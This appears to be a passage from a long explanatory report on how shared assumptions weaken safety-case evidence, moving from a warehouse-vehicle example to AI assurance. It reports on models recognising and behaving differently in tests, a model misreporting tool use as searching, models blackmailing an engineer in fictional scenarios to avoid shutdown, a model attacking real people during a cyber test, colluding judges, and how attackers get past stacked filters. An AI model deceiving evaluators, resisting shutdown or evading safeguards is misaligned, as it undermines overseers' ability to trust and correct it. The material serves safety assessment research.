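4. If this doesn't reduce the doubt enough, narrow the claim.

### Ranking the assumptions

The doubt that an assumption contributes is roughly

P(assumption is false) × P(claim is false if the assumption is false)

Both probabilities should take account of the evidence so far, because clean results can make a bad simulator more likely. For the six assumptions that all three lines of evidence in the warehouse share, an assessor might estimate:

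| Assumption | Chance it is false | Chance the claim is then false | Doubt contributed (percentage points) | Direct check | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No worker moves faster than two metres per second | 10% | 50% | 5.0 | Film the shift changes | 2 |
| 4. The sensors detect every person within 15 metres | 5% | 60% | 3.0 | Place dummies behind shelves | 5 |
| 3. The real vehicle brakes as well as the simulated one | 4% | 50% | 2.0 | Test the brakes on a wet floor | 1 |
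| 5. Keeping half a metre from people prevents dangerous failures | 2% | 30% | 0.6 | Ask outside engineers to review accident records | 10 |
| 10. The warehouse stays the same | 3% | 20% | 0.6 | Inspect the site and agree a rule for changes | 2 |
| 9. The installed controller is the one the team examined | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25 | Compare the files at every start | 0.5 |

These invented figures add up to about 11.5 percentage points of doubt. Per day of work, filming could remove up to 2.5 points, the brake test up to 2, and the sensor trials up to 0.6. The brake test should therefore come before the sensor trials, even though the assessor has more doubt about the sensors.

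### Testing an assumption directly

A check is useful only if it would probably reveal a false assumption. If u is the chance that the assumption is false and s is the chance that the check would then reveal it, a clean result leaves

u(1 − s) / (u(1 − s) + 1 − u)

With u = 10%, a check that would catch the problem 90% of the time reduces the chance to 1.1%, while one that would catch it 20% of the time reduces it only to 8.2%.

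The team should therefore look where the assumption is most likely to fail. Suppose somebody runs during 1% of all tasks, but only at shift changes, during one task in five. To have a 99% chance of seeing a runner, the team would need to film 459 randomly chosen tasks, but only 21 at shift changes. It should spread those 21 over several days, because people who run on the same day may share a reason, such as a late bus.

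Filming only at shift changes can show that workers run, but not how often they run over the whole day. If the team sees a worker run, it needs a random sample of tasks to estimate the frequency, and it also has to reconsider all three lines of evidence.

### Comparing a simulator with real use

An inaccurate simulator can contain the wrong situations or respond wrongly to the right ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI separated these errors for language models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the older model's last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They counted the bad answers to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release, then checked the predictions against real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases.

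For GPT-5.4, the worst prediction was about "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2.

To find the cause of the prediction errors, researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. Because the conversations were real, any difference from real use came from the artificial environment. To isolate the effect of the inputs, they also compared GPT-5.4's answers in those conversations with its answers in older ones. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

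The two errors can also partly cancel, so a simulator can match well overall and still be inaccurate. The warehouse team could make a similar comparison by replaying recorded traffic in the simulator and checking whether the simulated vehicle brakes as the real one did. It would separately compare the traffic the simulator normally generates with the recordings.

The method was most useful when behaviour changed. Among types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall.

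The comparison also has a shared assumption, because the same AI graders judged the answers before and after release. If the graders overlook some kind of deception, both rates will be too low and the prediction will still look accurate. The method can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

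### A second environment model

Another team can build a second simulator, and the developers can then repeat the proof or the tests with it. Building the second simulator takes about as much work as the first, often several months. The benefit may be limited, because programmers in the Knight and Leveson experiment overlooked some of the same cases even though they worked separately.

In the earlier warehouse calculation, a 5% chance of a bad simulator kept the doubt above 4.8%. If a second simulator had the same 5% chance, independently, this minimum would fall to about 0.25%. If the second simulator were bad in 40% of the cases where the first was, the minimum would be about 2%. Most of the possible benefit depends on keeping the second team from repeating the first team's mistakes. The second team should have different programmers and use different data, such as accident reports and interviews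 with night staff.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends measuring how far failures coincide, where experiments allow it, instead of assuming that they are independent. It also warns that diversity can make a system more complex and give attackers more ways to attack it. That warning applies mainly to extra components in the vehicle. A second simulator isn't part of the vehicle, so its main drawback is expense.

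### Test inputs from another source

New test tasks drawn from the training distribution miss the same situations that distribution does, as the earlier example of two controllers trained on one simulator showed. The warehouse team could instead take situations from near-miss reports at other warehouses, or ask forklift drivers what they worry about. Collecting these situations and turning them into tests might take a few weeks.

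But inputs from elsewhere may represent real use less well. Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the predictions were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The predictions were still right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

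An outside assessor could therefore get some useful evidence without the developer's data. The team should keep these results separate from those of the random tests, because the failure-rate formula does not apply to hand-picked situations.

### Separately written specifications and oracles

A second specification helps most if its author starts from the harm to prevent and has never seen the first one. For the warehouse vehicle, the author might study injuries from pallet trucks, and would then probably measure the safe distance from the edge of the pallet. Another person can write the test oracle from the same injury records, without reading either specification. Each document might take a safety engineer two weeks, and resolving the disagreements could take longer. The team should count the disagreements before correcting anything, so that it knows how far the original documents agreed.

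If an AI model drafts the specification, Zheng and colleagues want developers to check that the requirements can all be met at once, that each one traces back to a system requirement, and that the draft fits the system's observed behaviour. The last check needs care because, if the system already behaves dangerously, a specification that fits its behaviour may permit the danger.

Even a small error rate in the oracle can use up much of the permitted failure rate. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, give the example of a component that recognises stop signs. The assessor wants 99.99% confidence that it misses at most two signs in 1,000, so in a test with 100,000 pictures of stop signs it must miss fewer than 149. If one picture in 1,000 has a wrong label, and each wrong label might hide a miss, it must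 miss fewer than 64.

Kläs and colleagues assume the worst about wrong labels because pictures that are hard for people to label are often hard for the component too. Developers can estimate how often labels are wrong by having several people label the same pictures, but this will not reveal mistakes they all make.

### Field data

Supervised use of the real vehicle removes the need for most assumptions about the simulator, but it is slow and exposes people to some risk. The claim needs about 4,600 clean runs, which would take about nine weeks at 100 supervised deliveries a day.

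Field data depend on their own assumptions, namely that the supervisors notice near misses and that the months after the trial resemble the trial. A summer trial, for example, provides little evidence about wet floors in November. If the supervisors judge near misses by the half-metre rule, the trial also shares assumption 5 with the other evidence.

Developers of AI models also collect evidence from use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that look for failures. Monitoring after release can reveal errors in the fixed tests, but by then the model is already in use.

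The following table compares the options for the warehouse:

| Measure | Main cost | What it may still share with the existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings compared with the simulator | Filming, and agreement from the workers | Conditions missing from both |
| Second simulator | Several months of work | Data, and cases that both teams overlook |
| Test inputs from another source | A few weeks of collecting and converting | The oracle and the model of the vehicle |
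| Separate specification and oracle | About four weeks, plus resolving disagreements | Gaps in the accident records |
| Supervised use | About nine weeks, with some risk to people | The definition of a near miss |

### Training on cases like the test

An experiment at Anthropic shows how training can make a test less informative. Earlier research had found that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

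One approach was to train the model on thousands of invented scenarios with a similar structure, in which an AI had an unethical way to reach its goal and did not take it. In some versions, the AI also explained its ethical reasons. The other approach used ordinary conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. In these, the AI had no goal of its own and took no actions. The results were (a token is a word or part of a word):

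| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasons added | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The two final methods look equally good in the last column, but they differed in a separate automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike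 its training.

Training of this kind can weaken the test as evidence in a safety case, because it can raise the score without making the system much safer. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, that a safe model always passes the test, and that an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 9%. If training on similar cases lets 95% of unsafe models pass, a pass lowers that probability only to about 49%.

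Broad training data were not enough by themselves. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

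The experiments are good evidence that a separate audit can reveal a difference that the original test misses, but weaker evidence that advice training makes models safe in general. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models from one company, and say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests don't detect. They also compared many sets of training data on the same test, so the best score may be partly due to luck.

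The content of the final training stage may not determine how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different rules of conduct, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values. An assessor who wants to use experience with an earlier model as evidence about a new one should therefore compare their whole training histories.

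To keep an audit useful, a developer should withhold it from the people who choose the training data. Each time they change the data because of an audit result, the audit becomes a little more like part of the training. Withholding audits means that developers have to keep writing new ones and learn less from each one while the model is still in training.

### When models suspect a test

Behavioural tests of AI models also assume that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. This may be false if the model can tell the difference. Researchers have measured how often models suspect a test in several ways:

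- In a talk summarised as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described a rise from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models.
- Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such suspicions in the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.
- In a test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.
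- The company Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

These percentages come from different tests and definitions, so they don't form a single trend. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own earlier work. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests. These groups included mathematics and programming tests in which it had never voiced a suspicion about its alignment. It mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

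Those figures give a minimum for the total variation distance between the tests and real use:

0.989 − 0.054 = 0.935

A low failure rate in such tests therefore puts almost no limit on the failure rate in use, unless the assessor has other reasons to think the model behaves the same way in both. When the researchers reused real conversations, the model labelled 5.1% of them as tests, close to the figure for real use. This is encouraging, but a better detector might still find a difference between the reused conversations and real use.

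A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses an analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity, which linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit records. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But Anthropic said little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

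In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the task measured its behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would underestimate how often it cheats on this task without the line by a factor of about five.

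By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

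The 96% figure means that AISI's test cannot by itself show whether Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in use than in tests, because the model considered that it might be in a test in all but a few cases. Every other behavioural test that the model recognises has the same weakness, whoever wrote it.

Suppose an assessor begins with 50% doubt about a claim and thinks there is a 20% chance that the model behaves well only in tests. By the earlier formula, the doubt cannot fall below 17%, however many tests the model passes. Evidence from real use could reduce the 20% figure, and so could running the same test with and without signs that it is a test, though this roughly doubles the amount of testing. Proofs about what the model has permission to do don't depend on the assumption that it behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

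Bad behaviour in a test is evidence of a problem even if the model thought the setting was artificial, so an assessor shouldn't dismiss it for that reason. During a cybersecurity test by AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

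### Monitoring the operating domain

The evidence supports the claim only within the operating domain, so developers can add a monitor that checks whether the system is still inside it. The warehouse vehicle might measure floor moisture, light and the number of people nearby. If any of these goes outside its limits, the vehicle slows down or stops and calls a person.

Engineers can choose what to measure by working back from accidents. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a self-parking car. It uses a fault tree to trace a collision with a pedestrian back to conditions such as rain, fog, poor light and speed, then gives each condition measurable limits.

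Kläs and colleagues show how to include a monitor in the calculation. Suppose a share p of real situations lies outside the domain, and the monitor catches a share D of these. If the system might fail in every situation that the monitor misses, then

failure rate in use ≤ f(1 − p) + p(1 − D)

where f is the limit that the tests support inside the domain. In their stop-sign example, the domain is public roads in Germany, and 0.05% of use falls outside it. Half of that use is abroad, where satellite positioning catches 99% of cases, so D is 0.495. The monitor roughly halves the contribution from use outside the domain, from 0.0005 to 0.00025.

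The developers can justify this D because they know where the borders are and how accurate the positioning is. They have much less basis for a figure if the monitor is a learned program that looks for unfamiliar pictures. They can count its false alarms on pictures from inside the domain, but they have no representative sample of pictures from outside it. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such programs as a last line of defence without counting their effect in the calculation.

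A monitor also misses conditions it doesn't measure. If it checks light and moisture but not speed, a worker running on a dry, bright floor will not trigger it. Conditions can also be dangerous in combination when each is within its limit, such as slightly dim light and a slightly wet floor. And the system can fail well inside the domain, where the monitor raises no alarm.

A monitor trained on the same data as the controller can share the controller's errors. If that data comes from simulated traffic, the monitor might detect fog, because fog changes the whole picture, but classify a person kneeling beside a box as ordinary clutter. If both programs use the same camera, dirt on the lens can hide a person from both. If developers use the original test results to set the monitor's alarm limits, the monitor also depends on those tests.

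Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their limits with rules learned from simulation records, so errors in the simulator can carry over into the monitor. Their published example also shows why people should read such rules. In one set of conditions, a rule puts any car faster than about 44 kilometres per hour outside the domain, while another rule for the same light and visibility puts a car faster than about 57 kilometres per hour inside it if the rain is not too heavy.

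Developers often use another language model to monitor an AI agent's actions and reasoning. This behavioural monitoring can catch problems inside the domain, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it work are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A safety case that relies on such a monitor should therefore include new evidence for each new model.

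Besides the price of the equipment, the main drawback of a monitor is unnecessary stops. If a monitor wrongly stops the vehicle on 2% of 500 daily deliveries and each stop takes five minutes to clear, the warehouse loses 50 minutes a day. Managers may then be tempted to loosen the limits, so the safety case should specify who can change them.

### When to narrow the claim

Before paying for more evidence, the assessor should calculate how much doubt would remain if the result were good. The developers can stop gathering evidence once the doubt is below the permitted level. If even good results from every affordable check would leave too much doubt, they should narrow the claim. They should also narrow it if checking a particular use of the system would cost more than giving up that use.

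Suppose the permitted doubt in the warehouse is 3%, and the filming shows that workers do run at shift changes. The developers could broaden the environment model, retrain the controller and repeat the proof and tests, which might take eight weeks. Or they could stop the vehicle during shift changes, when 5% of deliveries take place. The narrower claim would be:

> Outside shift changes, the vehicle has fewer than one dangerous failure per 1,000 tasks in this warehouse.

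If the brake test and the sensor trials then find no problems, and each would have caught a problem nine times in ten, the two assumptions they check together contribute about 0.5 percentage points of doubt. The three unchecked assumptions contribute about 1.5 points, and the assessor might allow another 0.5 for running at other times. The total is 2.5%, which leaves half a point for assumptions that nobody has listed. If that seems too little, the ten-day review of the half-metre rule could remove up to 0.6 points of doubt.

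A narrower claim protects people only if something enforces it. In this example, a clock could keep the vehicle parked during shift changes. Suppose the tests support a limit of 0.0005, somebody runs during 1% of tasks and the clock prevents 97% of those encounters. The formula for monitors then gives

0.0005 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0008

which is below the claimed limit of 0.001. Without the clock, the result would be about 0.0105. The clock has to prevent at least 95% of the encounters for the claim to hold, so the team should check how many workers leave early.

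Developers can also narrow a claim by accepting a higher failure rate or setting an expiry date. Kläs and colleagues treat the share of use outside the domain as growing over time, as streets and signs change. If that share starts at zero and grows by 0.0001 a month, and the safety case allows up to 0.0005, developers need to renew the evidence after five months. If an AI model's behaviour in use remains uncertain, the developer might remove its access to email and payments and claim only that it cannot send messages or spend money.

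Narrowing a claim after a failure can also make the evidence look better than it is. If the vehicle fails twice near the loading doors and the team excludes that area, the remaining tests contain no failures partly because the team removed the failed ones. The cause of those failures, such as glare from a window, may also exist elsewhere. The team should find the cause and run new tests inside the smaller domain before it relies on the narrower claim.

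## How AI safety cases handle dependence between their evidence

Safety cases for advanced AI are recent, and many published ones are sketches or cover only part of an argument. An assessor can ask what each case claims, which assumptions its pieces of evidence share, whether it states this dependence, and how it combines the confidence each piece provides.

Alignment safety cases argue that an AI system does not pursue harmful goals of its own. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises them for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. AI researchers have mostly proposed writing one after development to justify deployment. Dependence between pieces of evidence is harder to fix by then, because the training, tests and monitors may already rely on the same data and graders. Developers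 who start early can plan for a second simulator or a separately written specification.

### A cyber-misuse case with seven components

Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence for a small fragment of their case about cyber risk, using hypothetical details. The fragment claims that if a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack appears, the company will detect it and take the AI system offline within seven days. This claim has three subclaims:

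- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The company updates its safety case within five days of detection.
- The company takes the system offline within one day of the safety case's main claim becoming false.

Each subclaim has its own evidence and a sideclaim that the evidence is relevant, for example that an emergency drill resembled a real emergency. Another sideclaim says that the three activities follow one another without delay. That makes seven components, and all of them have to hold. If the assessor has the same confidence p in each, 95% confidence overall requires

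p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.27%

under the product rule, or

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 99.29%

under the sum of doubts. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult for any of the claims, and a full safety case has many more components. With 70, each would need about 99.93%.

They note that the same budget, team and research may support the monitoring, the updates and the shutdown, so the three subclaims are not fully independent. They also say, mistakenly, that the sum-of-doubts rule assumes independence.

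Shared causes would make the 95% target easier to reach. If half of the doubt about each component came from one cause that would defeat all seven, such as an understaffed security team, 98.75% confidence in each would be enough. If the components could only fail together, 95% would do. The confidence required in each component is so high mainly because all seven have to hold.

Diverse evidence could lower the confidence required from each source. Barrett and colleagues suggest supporting a claim with two sources of evidence and an argument that they rely on different mechanisms. If each of the seven components had two independent lines of evidence, each line would need only about 91.5% confidence, because the chance of both being wrong would be 0.085 × 0.085, or about 0.7%. Two independent arguments for the whole fragment would help less, because each argument would still need about 96.4%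 confidence in every component.

A little shared doubt removes much of this benefit. If the two lines of evidence for a component shared half a percentage point of doubt, each would need almost 95% confidence. If they shared more than about 0.7 points, no amount of separate evidence would be enough.

Barrett and colleagues also give a formula for how much a second item of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁:

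P(claim | E₁, E₂) / P(claim | E₁) = P(E₂ | claim, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

New evidence adds most when it is likely if the claim is true but unlikely given the evidence the assessor already has. In the earlier warehouse calculation, a third line of evidence had a 99.8% chance of passing once two had passed, so it could raise confidence only by a factor of about 1.002. An assessor can quickly check whether more evidence is worth gathering by asking how likely a good result already is.

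The probabilities in a safety case can have a common source. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for collecting expert estimates, in which language models play the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but if one model plays every expert, the estimates may all share the same error.

### An alignment case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The safety case is meant to show that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes, such as sabotaging research with false results. People may be unable to check the agent's work, so the developers train it through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge model that simulates human judgement decides which one is right, and the training rewards them accordingly.

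The case needs four claims to be true:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

The first three claims amount to a training guarantee. For simplicity, Buhl and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, though they would prefer probabilities in a real safety case. If confidence in each of the four claims were 90%, the product rule would give about 66%.

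Three of the claims depend on the judge. To support claim 1, the developers need evidence that the agent is not deliberately avoiding high-reward strategies, but this evidence is much less useful if the judge rewards the wrong answers. Claim 2 requires the judge to favour correct answers, and claim 3 relies on further training with the same reward. If one kind of false argument always fools the judge, training will teach the agent to use it, and continued training will reinforce the habit. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors of judgement to average out, so they worry about systematic ones. They think obtaining good human judgements will be among the hardest parts of the case.

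Repeating a check does not remove this problem. Before anyone uses a research paper by the agent, a version of the same model debates the paper n times, and the paper has to pass every time. If 1% of flawed papers contain an argument that always fools the judge, at least 1% of flawed papers will pass, however many debates the developers run. Similarly, extra rounds of the prime-number test could not correct a faulty program.

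The judge model might also deceive the developers, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues hope the measures that prevent scheming in the agent will also work on the judge. This would create another shared assumption, because a weakness in those measures could affect both models.

They suggest adding other arguments, based on tests of the agent's behaviour or studies of its internal workings, and say that "combining independent arguments" might produce a decent case even if each has flaws. A developer who followed this advice would have to show that the arguments are independent, and they would not be if the tests used the same judge.

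The sketch deals more convincingly with dependence between the agent's errors. Nobody can tell in advance where the judge will fail, so Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors do as much harm as possible, as if an adversary had coordinated them. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions before the developers reset its computers, and one in 1,000 is wrong. The developers then have to show that ten coordinated bad actions could not cause an unacceptable outcome, but not that the errors are independent.

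This caution limits what the agent can do. The agent works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the developers reset regularly. Buhl and colleagues also say that nobody can yet make a strong argument from the sketch, partly because there is no robust way to show that a model has not held back during training.

### Seven alignment techniques and their failure modes

Developers often describe their safety techniques as layers, where one layer can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask to what extent these techniques fail under the same conditions. They tentatively conclude that many failure modes are common to several techniques.

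Their analysis covers seven techniques:

- Human feedback: people judge a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.
- AI feedback: another model judges the answers according to written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two AI systems argue in front of a judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
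- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task among AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

They compare these with seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- High cost: the technique makes a system so much more expensive or less capable that developers don't use it.
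- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable or improves very suddenly.
- Deception: early in their training, models start pretending to share their developers' goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is nearly as hard as doing it.
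- Dangerous generalisation: a model learns to behave well in training but behaves dangerously elsewhere.

The published table has the following pattern, where a dot means that the condition could defeat the technique and a question mark means that the answer is unclear:

| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
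|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | | ● | ● | | ● | ● | ● |
| AI feedback | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Weak-to-strong training | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Debate | ? | ● | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Representation engineering | | | ● | | | | ● |
| Scientist AI | ● | ? | | ? | | | |
| Iterated amplification | ● | | | | | | ● |

The text of the paper disagrees with the table in several places:

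- For Scientist AI, the table has a question mark under capability jumps, but the text concludes that they are a failure mode.
- For iterated amplification, the table has no dots under deception and collusion, but the text says that the technique may be prone to both.
- For representation engineering, the table and the main analysis include dangerous generalisation, but a later passage implies that the technique avoids it.

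These differences affect the conclusions. In the table, five of the 21 pairs of techniques share no dot, and all five include Scientist AI. If capability jumps can also defeat Scientist AI, the only such pair left is Scientist AI with representation engineering. Dung and Mai say it would take substantial research to find out whether Scientist AI can be combined with current training methods.

Every entry in the table is a judgement, and Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A dot shows that a condition might defeat a technique but not how likely that is, and two techniques with the same dot may still fail on different occasions. Readers therefore can't use the table to calculate the probability that techniques will fail together. The table also leaves out tests and monitoring, so it provides little information about how those would combine with training.

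Dung and Mai's comparison of failure modes is useful for deciding what to ask a developer. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes, so a safety case that cites them as three safeguards should explain which failures each would catch that the others miss. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode they share. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

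### When an adversary looks for shared weaknesses

Unlike failures of neighbouring valves, failures of an AI system's protections can be caused deliberately. An attacker will look for an input that gets past every protection, and a model that pretends to be aligned might do the same. Protections that rarely fail together in ordinary use could therefore fail together in these cases.

In ordinary use, the probability that two protections fail together is the average of the product of their difficulty functions, θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), over the inputs that arrive. An attacker can instead search for the input x that makes this product as large as possible.

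Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, independently. Together they miss one in 10,000, so an attacker who tries 10,000 different requests has a 63% chance of getting one through. A third independent filter with the same miss rate would reduce that chance to about 1%. But if the attacker can see which filter blocked each request and defeat each one with a separate trick, they might need only about 100 attempts per filter, or 300 in all. The third filter would then add about 100 attempts instead of multiplying the number needed by 100.

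Bensalem and colleagues cite measurements of how much an attack can weaken one protection. Leading language models without a dedicated check missed 12.24% of direct requests outside their permitted domain, and 70.72% when testers disguised the requests. Three checks that failed independently at these rates would all fail on 0.18% of direct requests and 35% of disguised ones. If the same disguised requests fooled all three, they would all fail on 71% of them. The measurements covered one check at a time, so they don't show whether 35% or 71% is more realistic.

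When a safety case covers deliberate attacks, the objection is a good reason not to multiply failure rates from ordinary use. Extra protections can still help, because an attacker has to be able to influence all of them. Careful wording might fool several models that read the same text, but it cannot get data out of a building with no outside connection. A text filter combined with a limit on the system's access is therefore harder to defeat than two text filters.

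Developers can measure part of this dependence by having testers attack the complete set of protections and counting how often an attack gets past all of them. The testers get as much information about which protection blocked them as a real attacker would. A more capable attacker may still find something the testers missed, so the worst-case assumption in the debate sketch is safer where a failure would be catastrophic.

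If the model itself is the adversary, a developer should not count more tests of a kind that it recognises as separate protection.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed that AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee's three components are a world model (also called an environment model), a safety specification, and a verifier, which establishes that the system satisfies the specification. The guarantee may be a proof or a limit on the probability of harm, but it always holds "with respect to the world model".

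This wording states the main assumption openly. The developers may use several world models, or give each a probability, so they do not need to be certain about any single one. But the calculation covers only those models, so the guaranteed limit does not account for the chance that none of them is adequate.

Supporters of the approach reasonably argue that critics can examine a written world model, while the assumptions behind a test campaign can go unstated. They add that the model only has to describe the effects that matter for the specification, and that it can err on the side of caution by allowing more than would really happen.

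*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn models that people can analyse mathematically, which would make the models easier to check. The agents would refine these models with experience, and developers could measure how much detail a simplified model loses and detect when behaviour departs from the specification.

The main reason for scepticism is that somebody still has to validate the world model. The verifier cannot do this, because verification assumes the model is correct. If the developers also train and test the system in the same model, a single error in it can undermine the proof, the training and the tests together, as in the warehouse example.

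Good predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe to rely on. A warehouse model might predict 99.9% of traffic correctly and still leave out workers who are running. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes how errors in observations, memory, predicted movements or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when developers update the model.

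Small errors also add up over time. If a model's predictions for one step differ from reality by a total variation distance of at most e, whatever the situation, then

total variation distance after T steps ≤ T × e

Suppose a warehouse task lasts one minute and the simulator makes ten predictions per second, or 600 steps. To keep the total distance below 0.0005, as in the earlier example, the error at each step has to be less than one in a million. The team can measure that error only in situations it has recorded, so it can't measure the error in situations it forgot.

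A cautious model avoids some of these problems but may be too restrictive to use. Bensalem and colleagues argue that guarantees made in advance about physical movement either share the limitations of a simulation or are too conservative to deploy in practice. Dung and Mai add that a mathematical definition of safety may be too narrow to exclude every catastrophe.

The sceptics seem right about machines that move among people and systems that influence people, since no one has a complete description of how people respond. But testing in an unstated model has the same weakness and makes it harder to see, so their argument does not show that the approach is worse than such testing. A developer who uses the approach should treat the world model as the largest source of shared doubt and have outsiders check it with data the team did not use.

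The British research funding agency ARIA supports related work through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The original plan in 2024 was to demonstrate useful AI systems with mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety.

The programme has since changed direction. In May 2026 its director, Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models and moved its £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

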